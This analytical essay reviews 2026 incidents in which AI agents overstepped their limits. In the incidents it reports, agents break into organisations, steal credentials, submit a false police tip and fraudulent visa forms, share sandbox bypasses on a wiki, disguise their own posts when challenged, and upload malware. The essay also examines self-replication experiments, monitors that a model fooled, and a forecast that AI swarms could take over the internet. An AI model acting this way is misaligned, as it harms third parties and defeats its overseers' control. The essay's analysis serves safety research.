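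The best-known case took place on 18 July. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the site's tip form as if it might have information about a killing.

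Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to detectives. In a statement, the department spoke of "real victims, grieving families" and said that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, stressed that months had passed before Anthropic told the police.

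An Anthropic model also submitted 20 applications for American visas through the State Department's public form, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites an official who said the department had processed none of them and that nobody had hacked its systems. The White House's AI task force nevertheless described "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. It said companies must report such incidents immediately, but did not say what would happen if they didn't.

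There is no public evidence of the intention to cheat that the word "fraudulent" suggests. Anthropic calls most of the October cases "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. That description fits the evaded limits better than the police tip. Haiku had been told to carry out tasks on random pages, and forms are among the most common things on a page.

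### How long each case went unnoticed

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | When it became public | What the discloser withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's agents on GitHub | 25–28 July 2026 | AISI's security team, 28 July | 4 August | Names of the project and the people targeted |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April 2026 | Anthropic, 24 July | 30 July | Victims' names and most transcripts |
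| Opus 4.6 incident | January 2026 | Anthropic, August | 9 September | Victims' names |
| Visa applications | May and August 2026 | Anthropic, late September | 9 October | Name of the agency, which the State Department confirmed |
| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic, apparently late September | 9 October | Some details, as in all the October cases |

Security professionals call the time between an intrusion and its discovery "dwell time". It was at most three days for AISI, about ten weeks for the police tip and more than six months for the Opus 4.6 incident.

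Long dwell times matter because a stolen password works until it is changed, and an owner who doesn't know about the theft has no reason to change it. At OpenAI, agents regained access on 19 July with keys that earlier agents had left behind. Other attackers can also keep using the weakness that let an agent in. Claude got into the three organisations with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, that any criminal could have used in the meantime.

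Evidence can also be lost during the delay, because many organisations delete their logs after a few months. A company that learns in August of a January break-in may be unable to work out what the intruder accessed, and it and everyone else then have to rely on the lab's account. Hugging Face could publish its own timeline of the July attack because it had caught the intruders within days.

Anthropic reported cases fairly quickly once it found them. In July, it took three days to notify the victims and another three to publish. In the autumn, it took a week or two to tell the police and the State Department. The White House's demand for immediate disclosure would speed up reporting, but most of the delay came before Anthropic had looked for cases. Requiring companies to report only the cases they find could also discourage them from looking.

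The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed nothing, and the Philadelphia police did not know about their tip until Anthropic told them. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and labs that have not searched their records may have more.

### How often, how severe and how preventable

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%, a rate nearly 2,000 times lower. Differences in method could explain most of that gap. AISI gave every agent internet access, gave some an exercise that looked impossible, and counted acts less serious than break-ins. Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained access, whether or not it did. Neither figure measures how often a customer's agent would do such things.

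AISI found no resulting harm, and a spam filter caught the police tip. Anthropic's summer incidents were worse, since the models took live data and credentials from companies that had no part in any test. But each of these models was working on the exercise it had been given, and Anthropic found no sign that agents coordinated or tried to hide evidence. AISI's case is more troubling in both respects, although fewer of the agents' efforts succeeded. Its worst agent edited its own posts to look innocent after Demir challenged it, and other agents picked up what an earlier one had left for them.

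Ordinary controls would probably have prevented most of these actions. Anthropic believes its four summer incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also tested its safeguards on the records of the three main incidents. The filters on Fable 5, its public model, would have blocked all three, and the checks in its programming tool would have blocked two. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that by 31 August Anthropic had also built a monitor that ends a test as soon as a model unexpectedly gets online. Anthropic had the benefit of hindsight, as OpenAI did in its later experiments.

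Even with that advantage, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness would have missed the PyPI attack, because it also accepted Mythos 5's argument that everything was simulated. A block on outgoing connections works regardless of what the model writes.

The October cases are harder to prevent in this way. In September Anthropic thought the summer's misbehaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to hack. The police tip was far milder, but it happened during a web task that involved no hacking. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. Customers who want an agent to book trains or fill in forms can't cut off web access. They could approve each form before the agent sends it, which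 would have stopped both the tip and the visa applications, but they would lose much of the time the agent saves.

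## The forecast that AI agents could take over the internet

The agents in these incidents did little lasting damage. But on 12 September 2026, three days after Anthropic corrected its account of its own cases, Dario Amodei warned that in six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize "the entire internet" and hold it with a "persistent botnet". He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the damage could keep growing if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

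The forecast's wording is narrower than most of the headlines. Amodei used "such a swarm" to mean one with greater abilities than the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July and a similar level of misalignment. He forecast that it could take over the internet, not that it would. The forecast window runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027. He did not say, when he made the forecast, what would count as taking over "the entire internet".

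His evidence was the July attack, milder incidents at other companies including Anthropic, and a sharp acceleration in AI progress since the summer, which he attributed to AI's growing role in building its successors. The incidents show that agents will attack computers without permission, and faster progress makes a more capable swarm likely. But none of this evidence involves a botnet. OpenAI's agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and in the passage containing the forecast he doesn't explain how agents would get from there to the whole internet. Three days later, Sabin remarked on the lack of specifics. Ciaran Martin's complaint in Johnson's article about the missing attack path covers how the agents would break in, how the botnet would persist and how it would escape law enforcement.

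At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argued again for slowing down, this time because AI was overtaking people "in domain after domain". This argument adds no step to the botnet scenario, and Amodei then turns to proposals for legislation. Anthropic's researchers had published something more helpful a month after the forecast. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported experiments on whether a model could spread across cheap household devices.

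To do what Amodei described, a swarm would have to get into its first machines, spread across very different systems, find computing power, keep its parts working together, survive attempts to remove it, and then cause the damage.

### Getting in

Numa Dhamani, who heads machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and expensive, even for AI agents, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. No single flaw gives an attacker access to every computer. An excellent exploit for one brand of router, for example, would give an attacker control of many routers but nothing else.

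A swarm could use many flaws, though, and recent models are good at finding them. OpenAI's agents found new flaws in two companies' software in July alone. Old flaws may matter just as much. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that WannaCry and NotPetya, which caused disruption around the world in 2017, exploited a flaw that could have been fixed months earlier. In their experiment, an AI system read public security notices and built working attacks on three flaws disclosed in 2026, after its model's training had ended. A company like Google can strengthen its defences, but Ortutay notes that schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to fix their software.

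Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, as the members of Project Glasswing do. This works best where somebody maintains the software. Many cheap connected devices never get an update, so a flaw found in one will probably stay open. Of all the steps in the forecast, breaking into a very large number of machines has the best evidence behind it, but there is no evidence that agents could break into nearly all of them.

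### Spreading from machine to machine

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks and stops at any machine where none of them works. An AI worm could devise a new attack for each machine, which would partly answer Dhamani's objection.

John Thickstun asked in September for evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems, but some had already been published in May. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of more than 1,000 experiments at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities. The researchers prompted an agent to break into a named server, find login details there, copy a model and its supporting software across, and start the copy. They counted a run as successful if the copy answered questions.

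| Model running the attack | Model it copied | Success rate, leaving out refusals | Success rate, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
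| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own files, so the researchers had them copy a Qwen model, which anyone can download. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures skill at installing a model on a hacked machine, and isn't evidence that Claude could get its own files out of Anthropic.

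For Qwen3.6-27B the researchers' records give a measured attack path, unlike the invented hospital figures. The model gained full control of the server in 28 of 48 runs, copied its files across in 27 of those 28, and got the copy working in 16 of those 27:

0.58 × 0.96 × 0.59 ≈ 0.33.

The researchers also started this model once on a rented machine in Canada and left it alone. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it spread to the United States, from there to Finland and from there to India, exploiting a different kind of flaw each time. If every hop had the same one-in-three chance of success, a chain of three would succeed about once in 27 attempts, so one successful chain is weak evidence of how often such chains would succeed.

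The test conditions were easy. Nobody was defending the servers, and each had one simple planted flaw. The application on each server also contained login details for the whole machine, which Air and colleagues admit is rare in practice. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and said the results might look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*.

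A worm can fail most of the time and still spread, as long as each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. With a 33% success rate, a copy that attacks four servers will produce 1.3 new copies on average. Each replication in Palisade's tests took 30 to 60 minutes, so time would hardly limit the worm's spread, but a shortage of targets might. A Qwen worm needs servers with powerful chips that are both reachable and vulnerable. Air and colleagues think that finding them is probably the main obstacle, though they did not test that step.

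Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, tested whether an AI worm could spread through a more varied network. They built a simulated company with 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and released the worm into it 15 times. After seven days without human help, the worm had gained administrator control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4. In some runs it reached a seventh generation of copies. This is the best evidence so far against the objection that the internet is too varied for such a worm to spread, though 33 machines are a very small sample of it.

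The Toronto network was also an easy target. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and no security software defended the network. The researchers had also compensated for the model's weaknesses with elaborate software that broke the attack into phases, reminded the model of what had failed, and supplied technical guidance as needed. A rogue swarm would have to build something similar. This is conceivable, since OpenAI's agents organised a message board and divided up work in July, but nobody has shown that a swarm can build such software.

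Zhou and Freeman's October experiments used household devices. Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, spread to all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials. The devices had a maintenance connection with no password, so the researchers described the result as an upper bound. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also reports that Anthropic had removed some security steps. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when doing them all in sequence.

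In all these experiments, people told the system to spread. Air and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether a model would do so unasked. In one test from 2025, more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when researchers put them under operational pressure and gave them the means. The AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts, even as success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Amodei's scenario doesn't require a model that values its own survival. The July agents collected credentials because these might help the group with a test, and agents might collect computers for a similar reason. It is harder to see why they would keep millions of computers after the test was over.

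Anthropic and OpenAI had been treating replication as less urgent. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2026 safety policy dropped replication from the abilities that trigger a particular level of safeguards, and that OpenAI had moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

### Finding computing power

Thickstun's main objection was that the best models need huge data centres, and Matt Tait's was much the same. The arithmetic supports them. A model's parameters are the numbers that training produces, and a computer has to hold them in memory to run the model at a useful speed. The labs keep the size of their best models secret, so suppose that one has a trillion parameters and that someone has compressed each to 4 bits:

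1,000,000,000,000 × 4 bits = 4,000,000,000,000 bits = 500 gigabytes.

The data-centre chips in Palisade's tests have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Six hold 480 gigabytes, so the model needs at least seven, plus room for the text it is working on. As a rough check on this method, the Qwen model with 122 billion parameters took up about 119 gigabytes, or nearly 8 bits per parameter, and ran on two of these chips.

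A frontier model can't run usefully on household devices. A home router might have half a gigabyte of memory. An attacker could in theory divide the model among a thousand routers, but every token would have to pass through all the pieces in turn. If each transfer between homes took a fiftieth of a second, a single token would take 20 seconds.

Zhou and Freeman tried a smaller model instead. Saxton reports that they connected 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran a model with 26 billion parameters across them. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 300-word email would take about 17 minutes. The AI Security Institute had let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt on its simulated company network. Using that many tokens at the TV boxes' speed would take eight years, though the actual time could be shorter because models can usually read faster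 than they write.

Even smaller models fit on a single cheap machine, but they are much less reliable. Saxton put a model with a billion parameters on the small computer that controls some of his household devices, and gave it three rules and a list of three devices. The model followed the rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that does not exist.

Another answer to Thickstun is that most of the hijacked machines don't need a model at all. In an ordinary botnet each machine runs a small program that waits for orders, and a few copies of a large model could issue those orders. Suppose that one set of seven chips produces 2,000 tokens a second, and that each hijacked machine needs 1,000 tokens' worth of new instructions a day because simple programs do everything else. Then one set can direct

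2,000 × 86,400 ÷ 1,000 = 172,800 machines.

Six sets, or 42 chips, could direct more than a million. Air and colleagues put the rent for two such chips at $5 to $8 an hour, so 42 would cost between about $2,500 and $4,000 a day. The workload is hypothetical, but a successful criminal group could afford the rent even if the workload were ten times as heavy.

People have already used hosted models in this way on a small scale. *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a man who told Google's model that he was an authorised security tester and had it help him hijack machines. The operator was human, so the case shows only that the setup works technically.

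Rob T. Lee told Sabin that the swarm's need for computing power gives defenders "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the swarm uses a commercial model, the company that runs it can notice and cut it off. If it uses an open-weight model, somebody has to pay for the chips. The argument about monitoring is stronger than the one about payment, because criminals already run AI on stolen accounts and at victims' expense. The Toronto worm ran its model at no charge on powerful machines it had hijacked, which also handled queries from the weaker ones. Monitoring works, but it also drives attackers elsewhere. Jacob Klein told Sabin that in a number of cases attackers had switched to open-weight models after running into Claude's safeguards.

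In Anthony Aguirre's version, a model rents its own hardware. It would still have to leave the lab and run without the cloud company noticing, and both steps are doubtful. A swarm could skip both by staying on the lab's own computers and sending orders from there, as the July agents did, but the lab could then switch it off.

So the models that could plan a very large attack need machines that defenders can find, while the models that could run undetected on home devices are slow and make mistakes. A botnet of 600,000 TV boxes would run 40,000 copies of Zhou and Freeman's model. Together, the copies would produce about 15,600 tokens a second, roughly as many as eight of the seven-chip sets imagined above, but from a far weaker model. Amodei's forecast requires a botnet that is both highly capable and hard to remove, and the experiments have so far produced these qualities separately. The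 Toronto worm came closest to combining them. Small models are improving quickly, and better ones would narrow the gap.

### Keeping command

Conventional botnets often rely on a few control servers, which the police can seize. Agents could instead communicate through almost any website that lets strangers leave text. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant wiki for German programmers as a message board. They left roughly 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 identities and shared ways to bypass their sandboxes. OpenAI had meant to give them read-only access to the internet, but the wiki accepted edits through the kind of request they could make. Researchers later found at least 10 more websites that OpenAI's agents had used in the same way.

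This weakens the idea that cutting one connection would stop a swarm from communicating. But exchanging messages is easier than directing a million machines, and the posts were public, so researchers could read them and other people could have added their own. An agent that takes instructions from a public page can't easily tell who wrote them, and a defender could post false ones. Botnet operators use cryptographic signatures to prevent this, and capable agents could presumably do the same.

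Coordination is a harder problem, and even the July agents sometimes obstructed one another. The Toronto researchers avoided this by building a shared store for stolen passwords and a service that assigned each target to a single agent. They tested the system on 33 machines, and nobody has published a test with thousands.

Jack Nelson of Ivanti doubts that a swarm needs such coordination. He told Sabin that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption. He is probably right about that, since agents can break things with little coordination. His argument is less convincing as a defence of the full forecast, because a million uncoordinated machines would not give anyone control of the internet.

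### Surviving removal

The word "persistent" makes the forecast much harder to fulfill. Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on household devices to double in number over a period of days. If it doubles every three days, the number of infected machines grows by 26% a day, and defenders have to clean or disconnect about 21% of them each day just to stop the growth. Starting from a single device, the worm would pass 600,000 after about two months if it didn't run out of vulnerable devices first.

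Defenders usually act on many devices at once. An internet provider can block a type of traffic for millions of customers, and a manufacturer can sometimes repair every device with one update. If defenders had to contact owners instead, removing a fifth of all infected machines every day would be extremely difficult, because few people would notice that someone else was using their TV box. A growth rate measured in days also gives people time to organise, whereas WannaCry had infected hundreds of thousands of systems within days.

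Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, thinks an AI worm might nevertheless be hard to contain. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), he worries about a worm that can improvise new ways to hijack devices and doesn't depend on a central service. If an update closed one flaw, such a worm would look for another.

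Almost none of the experiments bear on this disagreement. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding, and their defenders only watched. The worm did rewrite its own code a few times to get past local security controls, which is why they kept their safeguards on a layer of the system it could not reach. Air and colleagues point out that copying a model leaves obvious traces, such as a transfer of up to 119 gigabytes and a sudden load on expensive chips. They also cite a median of 10 days before companies detect an intrusion. That would be plenty of time for a worm that copies itself every hour, but the figure comes from intruders who were mostly trying to stay hidden, and a fast worm would be much easier to notice.

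The best real case is the attack on Hugging Face, which noticed the intruders and shut them out within days. Hugging Face had capable staff and a strong reason to act quickly. Owners of infected TV boxes have neither, which is the strongest argument for expecting an AI botnet to last. However, those boxes are also the machines least able to run a good model.

### Causing the damage

The sceptics and their opponents come closest to agreeing about the damage AI agents could do. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms "can actually cause many billions in damage today". They would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers, which doesn't require control of the internet. Past events suggest that he is right.

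| Event | Machines affected | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai, 2016 | About 600,000 at its peak | No reliable total |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Hundreds of thousands | Disrupted Britain's National Health Service |
| NotPetya, 2017 | No reliable total | More than $10 billion |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | About 8.5 million | $5.4 billion for large American companies alone |

Mirai was a botnet of cameras, routers and similar devices that made major websites unreachable for much of a day. It spread mostly by trying factory-set passwords. Academic researchers who tracked it counted its devices. The figures for the 2017 worms come from Guan and colleagues. The security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. Microsoft estimated how many Windows computers it crashed, and the insurer Parametrix estimated the losses of the Fortune 500 companies.

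The internet has more than 20 billion connected devices, so Mirai controlled about 0.003% of them at its peak, and the CrowdStrike update disabled about 0.04%. Each caused serious trouble because of what the affected machines did or could do together. Expensive equipment makes up a small part of the internet, and much of it depends on a few suppliers. For example, NotPetya spread through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program, then damaged companies worldwide.

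Agents have already tampered with this kind of supplier. Franzen cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a library from which programmers install software, in May 2026. Researchers linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages. AISI's worst agent tried to insert harmful code into an open-source project, and Mythos 5 uploaded malware to PyPI that ran on 15 systems. None of these incidents caused losses close to NotPetya's, but all followed the route Madduluri describes.

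The damage Amodei describes would still be far greater than the damage from these events. "Hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, which is 20 times the damage from NotPetya. An attacker could reach that total by hitting several major suppliers at once or by keeping systems down for weeks. Most victims of the CrowdStrike outage could begin repairs within hours because the company admitted its mistake and explained how to fix it. A hostile swarm would not do that, and it might also attack the backups.

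Greg Notch called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched", and Dhamani told Sabin that the useful question was "what 'take over' means operationally". The phrase has at least two possible meanings. It could mean that a swarm controls most of the world's connected devices at once and keeps control of them, as the words "the entire internet" suggest. The swarm would have to succeed against phones, bank mainframes, military networks and the cloud companies' own systems, which all have different defenders, and no experiment has come close to this. It could also mean making important parts of the internet unusable for long enough to cause enormous losses. This needs far fewer machines, and people have done it on a smaller scale without AI.

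Madduluri and Nelson were defending the claim that AI agents could cause very costly disruption, while Dhamani and Notch were mostly attacking the literal claim that agents could take over the internet. Very costly disruption within the forecast's timeframe is plausible, though the first cases are more likely to involve a human operator than a test that got out of control. The literal forecast has little support. The weaker claim would have served Amodei's case almost as well, since disruption on the scale of NotPetya would justify most of the precautions he wants.

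### What should be visible by March and September 2027

Amodei wrote about what a swarm of AI agents could do, so a year without a takeover would not refute his forecast. To test it, evaluators would have to measure that ability. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks it reasonable to consider that models might spread by themselves, but she told Reuters not to treat the scenario as a prediction. She said the likelihood is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

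Zhou and Freeman have supplied a useful early check. They expect small models, if they keep improving at their historical rate, to match GLM-5.2's ability to replicate from start to finish by the end of 2026. For the later dates the following tests would be reasonable, though neither Amodei nor his critics have agreed to them:

| By | If the forecast is on course | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | A model with 30 billion parameters or fewer completes every step of replication in Anthropic's simplified tests | Small models still fail when they have to join the steps together |
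| 12 March 2027 | Agents find their own targets on a varied test network and spread faster than active defenders can remove them | They succeed only against planted flaws with nobody defending |
| 12 September 2027 | A swarm keeps most of a test network of thousands of machines for weeks after defenders have discovered it | Defenders recover the network within days |

The March test would cover what the Palisade and Toronto experiments left out. If agents failed it, a takeover of the internet by September would be hard to believe, though passing would not show that they could achieve one. The September test is easier than the takeover Amodei forecast because it involves thousands of machines rather than billions. If the best models available that month could not pass it, his timetable would have been wrong.

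Events outside the laboratory could also provide evidence. Cloud companies might find models running on rented machines with no identifiable customer behind them, or an AI worm might keep spreading for weeks after security companies had published ways to detect it. Investigators would then have to establish whether a person had launched the worm. A criminal's worm would confirm much of the attack path, including how long such a worm can survive, but not whether agents would launch one themselves.

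The labs may also slow down, as Amodei asked them to. His timetable assumed that AI would keep improving at an accelerating rate, so if the forecast failed in a year when labs deliberately slowed progress, that would be weaker evidence against his reasoning. Evaluators should therefore record which models they tested and how much more capable those were than the ones that attacked Hugging Face. If much more capable agents still couldn't keep control of a defended network, slower progress would not explain why the forecast failed.

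## Lab staff who put numbers on human extinction

Amodei's forecast about the internet is technical and includes dates, so evaluators can design tests for it. In the week before he published it, other staff at Anthropic and OpenAI warned that AI might end human control of the world or kill everyone, a probability that no test network can measure.

### What Pachocki, Coxon and Hubinger said

OpenAI's chief scientist spoke first, on 6 September. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) called for "extreme caution" and for slowdowns across the industry, but gave no probability of extinction. He based his call mainly on internal results at OpenAI, which led him to expect that AI could keep improving at its present speed until it reached recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive the development of better ones.

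He also explained why he thought control was getting harder. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought to find out how it behaves, and avoids training the model on that text in case it learns to hide things. OpenAI's evaluations indicate that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI does have to train models on those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing their reasoning down. Pachocki's other evidence was the July attack, in which the agents refused to trick people but broke other limits that OpenAI thought it had taught them.

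Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic two days later. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quotes his prediction of "superhuman systems that can hack anything". Pachocki was more careful, writing that agents would get into "any but the most secure infrastructure".

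Coxon's case was mostly about incentives. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* summarises his view that the labs' safety work is real but inadequate given the commercial pressure, and that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he added that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would have to.

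Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. He considered the risk from current models low but worried about superintelligence that might result from recursive self-improvement. GDN Online noted that he did not explain how it would kill everyone.

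Coxon's best-known claim is that his colleagues, the people building AI, "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several Anthropic researchers confirmed this. One of them, Samuel Marks, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). This is good evidence that the fear is common inside Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the fear is justified.

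The size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether his claim is true. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the more than 100 million views of Coxon's post with 6.1 million for a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg's explanations include public anger about data centres and an "availability cascade", in which a claim, true or false, comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it.

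### What "more than 10%" means

Hubinger's figure for human extinction by 2036 is a personal degree of belief, which expresses how strongly he expects the event given everything he knows. An insurer can estimate drivers' risk of crashing by counting crashes among similar drivers, but there are no past human extinctions to count. Hubinger thinks extinction by 2036 is more likely than drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten, a 10% chance.

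An AI researcher's "p(doom)" is their estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Two people with the same information can give different estimates without either making an arithmetic mistake. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, as saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Hinton's own guess is 10 to 20%.

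The guesses vary widely, and they don't all describe the same event. The ones below come from that article and from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

| Person | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
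| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom", not further defined |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | No figure | "Doom", which he thinks much less likely than a nuclear holocaust |

Things could go very badly without everyone dying, for instance if people survived but lost control of their society. Amodei, who said 25%, and Hubinger, who said 10%, might therefore hold much the same opinion.

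Axios reports that people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Other people hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. If Hubinger meant it as shorthand, the number is less informative than it looks, but uncertainty is a poor reason to treat the risk as zero. The philosopher's essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that people who dismiss the danger must either be confident that it is negligible or be willing to ignore a non-negligible risk, and that both positions seem unreasonable.

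Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. A single figure such as Hubinger's has to average over futures in which governments restrain the labs and futures in which they don't. If his warning led to effective restraint, it would reduce the risk.

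### How someone could defend such a number

One way is to split the claim into steps, as security professionals do with an attack path. Hubinger's post doesn't do this, but suppose that someone gives a 60% chance that AI reaches superintelligence within ten years, then a 50% chance that it has goals nobody intended, a 60% chance that people fail to stop it, and a 60% chance that it kills everyone. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The result is

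0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.11.

A sceptic who halves each of these invented figures gets 0.7%, a sixteenth of the original result. The two people disagree only moderately about each step, yet one thinks extinction is a serious possibility and the other thinks it very unlikely. They can't tell from the calculation who is right, but they can see what to argue about.

Recursive self-improvement, the step Hubinger singled out, is disputed. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear a more capable successor, much as people do. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects AI to speed up research but thinks human bottlenecks and the models' uneven abilities will keep the gains far below what many lab staff predict. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but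 takes seriously the risk of AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure.

Alongside Pachocki's essay, OpenAI published figures on its own research that provide some evidence on this step. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. But when agents succeeded at a task lasting four to eight hours, a person had usually stepped in at least once, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning. AI was therefore making OpenAI's researchers more productive but was still some way from replacing them. The figures don't cover the later steps, such as whether people could stop a hostile system.

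A forecaster's record is another possible defence of these estimates. If someone has given a 10% chance to a hundred different events and about ten of them have happened, that person's next 10% deserves some respect. Lambert grants that many of the people who now expect rapid self-improvement have been "right again and again" about AI's abilities. But extinction also depends on how governments, armies and companies would respond, and people who are good at predicting AI's abilities may not be good at predicting those responses.

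Waiting until 2036 won't do much to show which extinction forecast was more accurate. Someone who now considers forecasts of 10% and 0.1% equally likely to be right should still give the 10% forecast a 47% chance of being the right one if humanity survives until then.

EA Crux Project's *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk* lists a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, whose median estimate of the risk was 5% over the next hundred years. It also lists a tournament in which superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave 0.38%. The questions differed somewhat, but the gap between the researchers and the forecasters is still wide. Both results predate the AI systems of 2026, and opinion surveys in this field go out of date quickly. Brookings reports that in March 2025, 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general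 intelligence. By September 2026, according to Axios, an unreleased OpenAI model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. That doesn't prove the 76% wrong, but some of them have probably changed their minds.

None of these defences gives a security team the flaw to reproduce, traces to search for or attack path that it usually works with. Hubinger's warning is about a system that nobody has built, and he already agrees that today's models pose little risk, so testing them can't show whether he is right.

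The founders of Axios called the warnings from Anthropic's staff "impossible to validate or appraise", but Axios also argued that it seemed reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models. That access is a better reason to listen to Pachocki, because he referred to specific results. An outside evaluator could ask OpenAI for the results behind his view of self-improvement and for the tests that show its monitoring getting worse, but could not ask for the evidence behind the 10% estimate in the same way.

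### Missing evidence and hidden assumptions

In the Fortune article *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not answered the most essential question, which is what people are supposed to do. Coxon named no project to shut down and proposed no law. Forlini also wanted emails, screenshots or examples of executives ignoring warning signs. She quoted the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company because he had revealed nothing secret.

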